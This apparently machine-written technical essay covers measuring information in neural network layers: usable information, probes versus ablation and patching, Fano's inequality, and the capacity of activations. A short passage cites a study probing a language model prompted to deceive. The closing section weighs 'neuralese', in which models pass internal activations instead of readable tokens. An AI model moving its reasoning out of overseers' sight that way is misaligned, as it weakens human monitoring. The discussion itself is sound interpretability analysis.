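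| Linear reader's information about x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the last row follows from a short calculation. To predict the XOR from the plain code, a reader needs low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores in each pair add up to the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so the reader can't make one pair low and the other high. Because the prediction loss is a convex function of the score, any confidence that lowers the loss on one input raises it at least as much on others. The best reader therefore gives every input a score of zero and predicts a probability of 1/2, which is no better than predicting without the code.

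Which code is more useful depends on what the next layer has to compute. A linear readout cannot recover x₂ from the XOR code, just as it cannot recover the XOR from the plain code.

A code can also be easy to decode but fragile. According to Amjad and Geiger, a good representation for classification should be informative about the class, be compressed, allow a simple decision rule, and be robust to small disturbances. Mutual information measures only the first two properties.

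Amjad and Geiger show that two networks in one example have the same mutual information with the input and with the class. Inputs of class 0 have a first coordinate between 0 and 0.5 and a second close to 0. Inputs of class 1 have a first coordinate close to 0 and a second between 0.5 and 1. The first network outputs the sum of the coordinates, which leaves almost no gap between the classes, and the other outputs only the second coordinate. If noise moves a class 1 input from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.4), the first network, with its threshold at 0.5, misclassifies it. The other can put its threshold at 0.25 and still classify the input correctly.

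### Usable information

To measure what a limited reader can extract, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition. The researcher first chooses a class V of decoders. Each decoder f turns an activation t into a probability f(c|t) for every possible label c. The remaining uncertainty about the label C is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the class can achieve:

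H_V(C|T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(C|T)].

H_V(C) is the corresponding value for decoders that receive no activation. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|T).

Xu and colleagues also require that the class include decoders that ignore their input, so seeing the activation can never make the best prediction worse. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if T and C are independent.

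For the XOR of two fair bits, H_V(C) is 1 bit. With linear readers and the plain code, H_V(C|T) is also 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. With the XOR code, raising the weight on the second number brings the reader's loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

If the class contains every possible decoder, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. If the decoders are linear and predict a Gaussian with a fixed variance, it gives the variance that a linear regression explains. The recoverability that Spiridonov and colleagues measured for convolutional layers is this explained variance divided by the total variance.

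Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose key an attacker could find with unlimited computing time. The encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but someone with ordinary computing power learns nothing until the message is decrypted. Similarly, when a network is injective, every hidden layer has the same mutual information with the label, yet a linear decoder may recover little of that information from an early layer and nearly all of it from the last. The increase in usable information from layer to layer shows that the network has made the label easier to decode.

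Usable information is also easier to estimate. A researcher trains a decoder from the class, called a probe, and measures its average loss on new examples. Suppose a linear probe for ten equally common digits has a loss of 0.4 bits. Then the usable information is at least log₂ 10 − 0.4 ≈ 2.92 bits, apart from sampling error, because the best decoder in the class can't have a higher loss than the trained one. Xu and colleagues prove that for typical restricted classes the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Their bound on the error has two parts. The first grows with the decoders' ability to fit random noise. The second doesn't depend on the class, and is 0.3 nats for 10,000 samples at 98% confidence if the decoders' log-probabilities stay within 5 nats of zero.

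### The cost of choosing the decoders

The number now depends on the researcher's choice of decoder class, much as a binned entropy depends on the bins. For the plain code, the sigmoid reader extracts zero bits about the XOR, while decoders that divide the activations with a straight line and assign any probability to each side can extract 0.31 bits. The best line separates (1, 1), where the XOR is certainly 0, from the other three states, where it is 1 in two cases out of three. Both kinds of decoder could reasonably be called linear. A decoder with a small hidden layer extracts the full bit.

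Making the decoder class very large doesn't solve the problem, because in an injective network, sufficiently powerful decoders recover everything from every layer, and the usable information becomes the same constant as the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Comparing layers therefore means comparing how easily a particular kind of decoder can read them.

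Linear decoders are well justified because the next layer of a feedforward network also begins with weighted sums. If their weights are unrestricted, the scale of the activations doesn't affect the estimate, since a decoder can compensate for any invertible linear change. But researchers often penalise large weights, and the guarantee that Xu and colleagues derive for linear decoders assumes a limit on the size of the weights. Multiplying all the activations by 10 can then increase the estimate, because the decoder can make the same predictions with smaller weights. Researchers therefore need to report the class of decoders, the penalty and any rescaling of the activations along with the estimate.

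### Information present and information used

A probe can detect information in a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose someone adds a unit to an image classifier that outputs 1 for photographs with a bright background and 0 for the rest, and sets all the unit's outgoing weights to zero. If half of the photographs have bright backgrounds and this brightness is independent of the layer's other activations, the layer's entropy rises by 1 bit. A probe can now predict background brightness perfectly from the layer, but the classifier's predictions don't change.

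Trained networks rarely have units with outgoing weights of exactly zero, but changes in several units can cancel out and leave the next layer unaffected. In the small network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, a layer of 10 units feeds a layer of 7. The weights between them turn 10 numbers into 7 sums, so the activations can change in at least three independent directions without affecting the next layer. The entropy of the 10-unit layer includes variation along these directions.

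Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that in trained models, too, probes can be highly accurate for properties the model doesn't need for its task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites this finding in setting out standards of evidence for claims about what language models represent.

To test whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Ablation removes the part of the activation that encodes the information before the remaining layers run. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that a different input produced at the same place. If the output changes as predicted, and a comparable but unrelated change to the activations has less effect, this is evidence that the later layers use the information.

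Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer that counts up to ten shapes in an image. The model has an activation for each patch of the image and a separate summary activation for the whole image. For a pair of images with one and two shapes, the results were:

| Activation | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching on the predicted count |
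|---|---|---|---|
| A shape present in both images | Middle | Weak | Changes it from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1 |
| A shape present in both images | Final | Above 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary | Middle | Reaches about 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary | Final | Above 90% accuracy | Changes it as expected |

Probing alone would have suggested the wrong layers for the activations of individual shapes. The lack of effect in the last layer is unsurprising, since a standard vision transformer classifies the image from the summary activation and has no later step that could use the others. The result for the middle layers is more informative, and it also held in 20 pairs of images, though patching often moved the prediction only part of the way. For example, with a single shape present in both images, the prediction could rise from 1 to 2 but never reached the correct count of 3. All the results come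 from one trained model and very simple images.

### An experiment with brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to match the type of the most recent bracket still open. They could also decode nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the activations, though not very precisely. In their basic model, the decoded values had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

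They then removed the directions that encoded distance, and separately blocked the model's attention to the matching bracket. They measured accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove 2 directions that encode distance | 0.000 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 directions that encode distance | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |
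| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | −0.014 |

The last two rows are for harder versions of the task, with more types of bracket, deeper nesting or both. Removing the directions that encoded depth also had no effect in these versions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model depends on attention to the matching bracket and not on the decoded directions for depth and distance.

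Two of their additional tests weaken the second half of this conclusion. In the first, they removed the probe directions from the vectors that determine attention, instead of from the activations, and attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from a normal value of nearly 1. They acknowledge that the attention step probably uses what the probes decode. In the second, they removed the direction that a probe used to identify the type of the open bracket, which had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. But the model can't choose the right closing bracket without using the type, so removing a direction can have a small effect even when the model uses the information.

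### Why removing one direction is not enough

Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Setting that copy to zero gives (0, y) and makes the probe useless, but a new probe can read the second copy without error. The network's accuracy collapses if the next layer uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

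Jiang tested this in small sequence models by training a new probe after each ablation. In one transformer trained on brackets, the ablation reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but the probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before and after. In a model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and the new probe's was 0.988 after. The ablation had made one decoder fail but left the information usable by linear decoders almost unchanged.

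A more thorough method trains a probe, removes its directions, trains another, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues used a procedure like this in 2021 to test whether language models use grammatical properties. When Jiang applied it to two pretrained models, the models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their original accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 0.03. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing all the readable directions eliminated nearly all of it.

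In every pretrained model Jiang studied, the layer where a property was easiest to decode came several blocks after the layer where removing it did the most damage. The removal method covers only linear decoders, as Jiang acknowledges, so the property may survive in a nonlinear form. The removed directions may also carry other information that the task needs. A researcher can reduce both problems by retraining the probe, including a nonlinear one, and comparing the damage with that from removing other directions in which the activations vary as much.

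*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a larger language model that answered true-or-false questions under a prompt to deceive. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, representing each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading considerably but changed the model's answers much less. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on had a larger effect on the answers, though it changed the probe's reading less.

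### The same argument in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this debate about the brain. Many of them train a decoder to identify what a person or animal is seeing from recorded brain activity, then say the activity contains information about the image. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), Lee de-Wit and colleagues objected that Shannon's theory describes a message that passes from a sender to a receiver. In a decoding study the receiver is the experimenter, and the experimenter's success in decoding the activity doesn't show that any other part of the brain decodes it.

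In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Romain Brette argued that a neural code is a correspondence that an experimenter establishes under particular conditions, and that the neuron's response doesn't include those conditions. Suppose a neuron fires more for vertical lines and also for lines with high contrast. An experimenter who keeps the contrast constant can infer the orientation from the firing rate, but once both vary, a high rate could result from either. The entropy of an artificial layer likewise depends on the researcher's choice of inputs.

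One reply is that other neurons are receivers too. A neuron responds roughly to a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear decoder approximates what the next neuron could read in a single step. This only partly answers de-Wit's objection, because the next neuron may not read what the decoder can. Stimulation experiments provide stronger evidence. In 1990, while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated small groups of neurons that responded to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction.

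Researchers who study artificial networks are in a better position to answer the objection because they know every connection and can repeat an intervention on thousands of inputs. Another reply applies to both brains and artificial networks. A receiver cannot use information that a layer lacks unless that information arrives by another route.

### What information does settle

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes that reply quantitative. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes with an error rate of 5%, and every image has to pass through a layer T. The network's guess depends only on T. Given the guess, the remaining uncertainty about the class C has two parts:

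1. Whether the guess is right. With an error rate of 0.05, this is 0.29 bits.
2. Which class is correct if the guess is wrong. This arises in 5% of cases and leaves nine classes, so it is at most 0.05 × log₂ 9 = 0.16 bits.

Someone who knows T can work out the guess, so H(C|T) is at most 0.44 bits before the two parts are rounded. The layer's information about the class is therefore at least

I(C;T) ≥ log₂ 10 − 0.44 = 2.88 bits.

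Other error rates give these minimum values:

| Error rate | Minimum information about the class, bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 |
| 1% | 3.21 |
| 5% | 2.88 |
| 20% | 1.97 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0 |

The minimum applies to every layer on the only path from input to output. It doesn't apply to a layer that a skip connection bypasses, because information can reach the output through the skip connection instead. The error rate alone determines the minimum, so it doesn't depend on bins, noise or any assumption about the activations.

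A researcher can check the estimate against the network's error rate, provided both come from the same inputs. If the error rate is 5% and the estimated information about the class in such a layer is 2 bits, then either the estimate is too low or the bins have merged activations that later layers can distinguish. This result would be a reason to use narrower bins, not evidence that the layer has lost information about the class.

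The inequality also works in the other direction. If a layer really has only 1 bit of information about which of the ten classes an input belongs to, later layers cannot bring the error rate below about 42%. Counting the possible outputs sometimes gives a stronger limit. A deterministic network that passes everything through two binary neurons can output at most four of the ten classes, so its error rate is at least 60%, whereas Fano's inequality for a layer with 2 bits gives a minimum of only 19%.

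But a high value doesn't guarantee accuracy. A linear output unit can't predict the XOR from the plain code, even though the code contains the full bit of information about it. So correlations between entropy estimates and benchmark scores, like those reported for language models, can't explain on their own why one model does better than another.

### Capacity and use

An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so the activation has about 3,900 times the capacity. Capacity measures how many different states the computer's memory could hold, not how many the model produces or can use.

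The entropy is often much lower than the capacity because a deterministic model's activation can't have more entropy than the text it is computed from. After a single token, the model can produce at most 100,000 different activations, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the activation has at most 16.6 bits of entropy, however many numbers it contains. Even if every token were completely random, the text would need nearly 4,000 tokens to have as many bits of entropy as the activation could store.

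*AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI published in April 2025, uses this comparison to explain a possible change in how language models reason. Current models can pass the results of their last layers back to their first layers only by writing a token. In the scenario, future models pass back the whole activation instead, a technique called neuralese, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information". The arithmetic is correct for capacity, but the word "potentially" is necessary because an activation may not use all of its capacity. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* makes a different claim when it describes the same comparison as quantifying the total information loss.

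Writing a token need not lose any information in Shannon's sense. The model computed the activation from the preceding text, which is still available when it processes the next token, so the text and the weights together determine the activation. But the next pass lacks the finished result of that computation. It can repeat the earlier steps, but it has only a fixed number of layers in which to go beyond them. The model therefore loses usable information, as if it had an encrypted message instead of the decrypted one, and counting the bits in an activation doesn't measure that loss. *AI 2027* also makes this argument about the number of successive steps, and the argument doesn't depend on the factor of 1,000.

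In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) show how much of a vector's capacity a model can read. They placed one extra vector before a text and, leaving the model's weights unchanged, adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model correctly predicted the text's tokens, each given the true preceding tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy.

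Some of those tokens would have been predictable without the vector. To measure what the vector itself contributed, Kuratov and colleagues compared the model's total prediction loss with and without it. The difference has the same form as usable information, with the language model as the decoder:

| Vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B | Bits |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity at 16 bits per number | 65,536 |
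| Optimised vector, text from books | about 4,900 |
| Optimised vector, random words | about 4,500 |
| Ordinary vector for one token | at most 17 |

The model could thus read about 7% of what the vector can store, which is still nearly 300 times as much as one token can carry. The longest random text was only half as long, at 792 tokens, but the number of bits was almost the same, which suggests that the limit is on information rather than length. When texts were too long to store perfectly, the vector still reduced the total loss by about the same number of bits.

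The width of the vector doesn't determine this limit. Pythia-2.8B uses wider vectors than Llama-3.2-1B but could store only 128 tokens, while Llama could store 512. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pre-training allows a model to use more of the space, but they don't establish which characteristics matter.

Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector separately for one known text, which took a lot of computation. This is an important limitation when applying their result to neuralese, because a model that passed activations back to itself would have to produce a useful vector in a single pass. The trained encoders they review work more like this, and typically fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. *AI 2027* guesses that, when it was published, the performance gain from neuralese was small compared with the loss in training efficiency.
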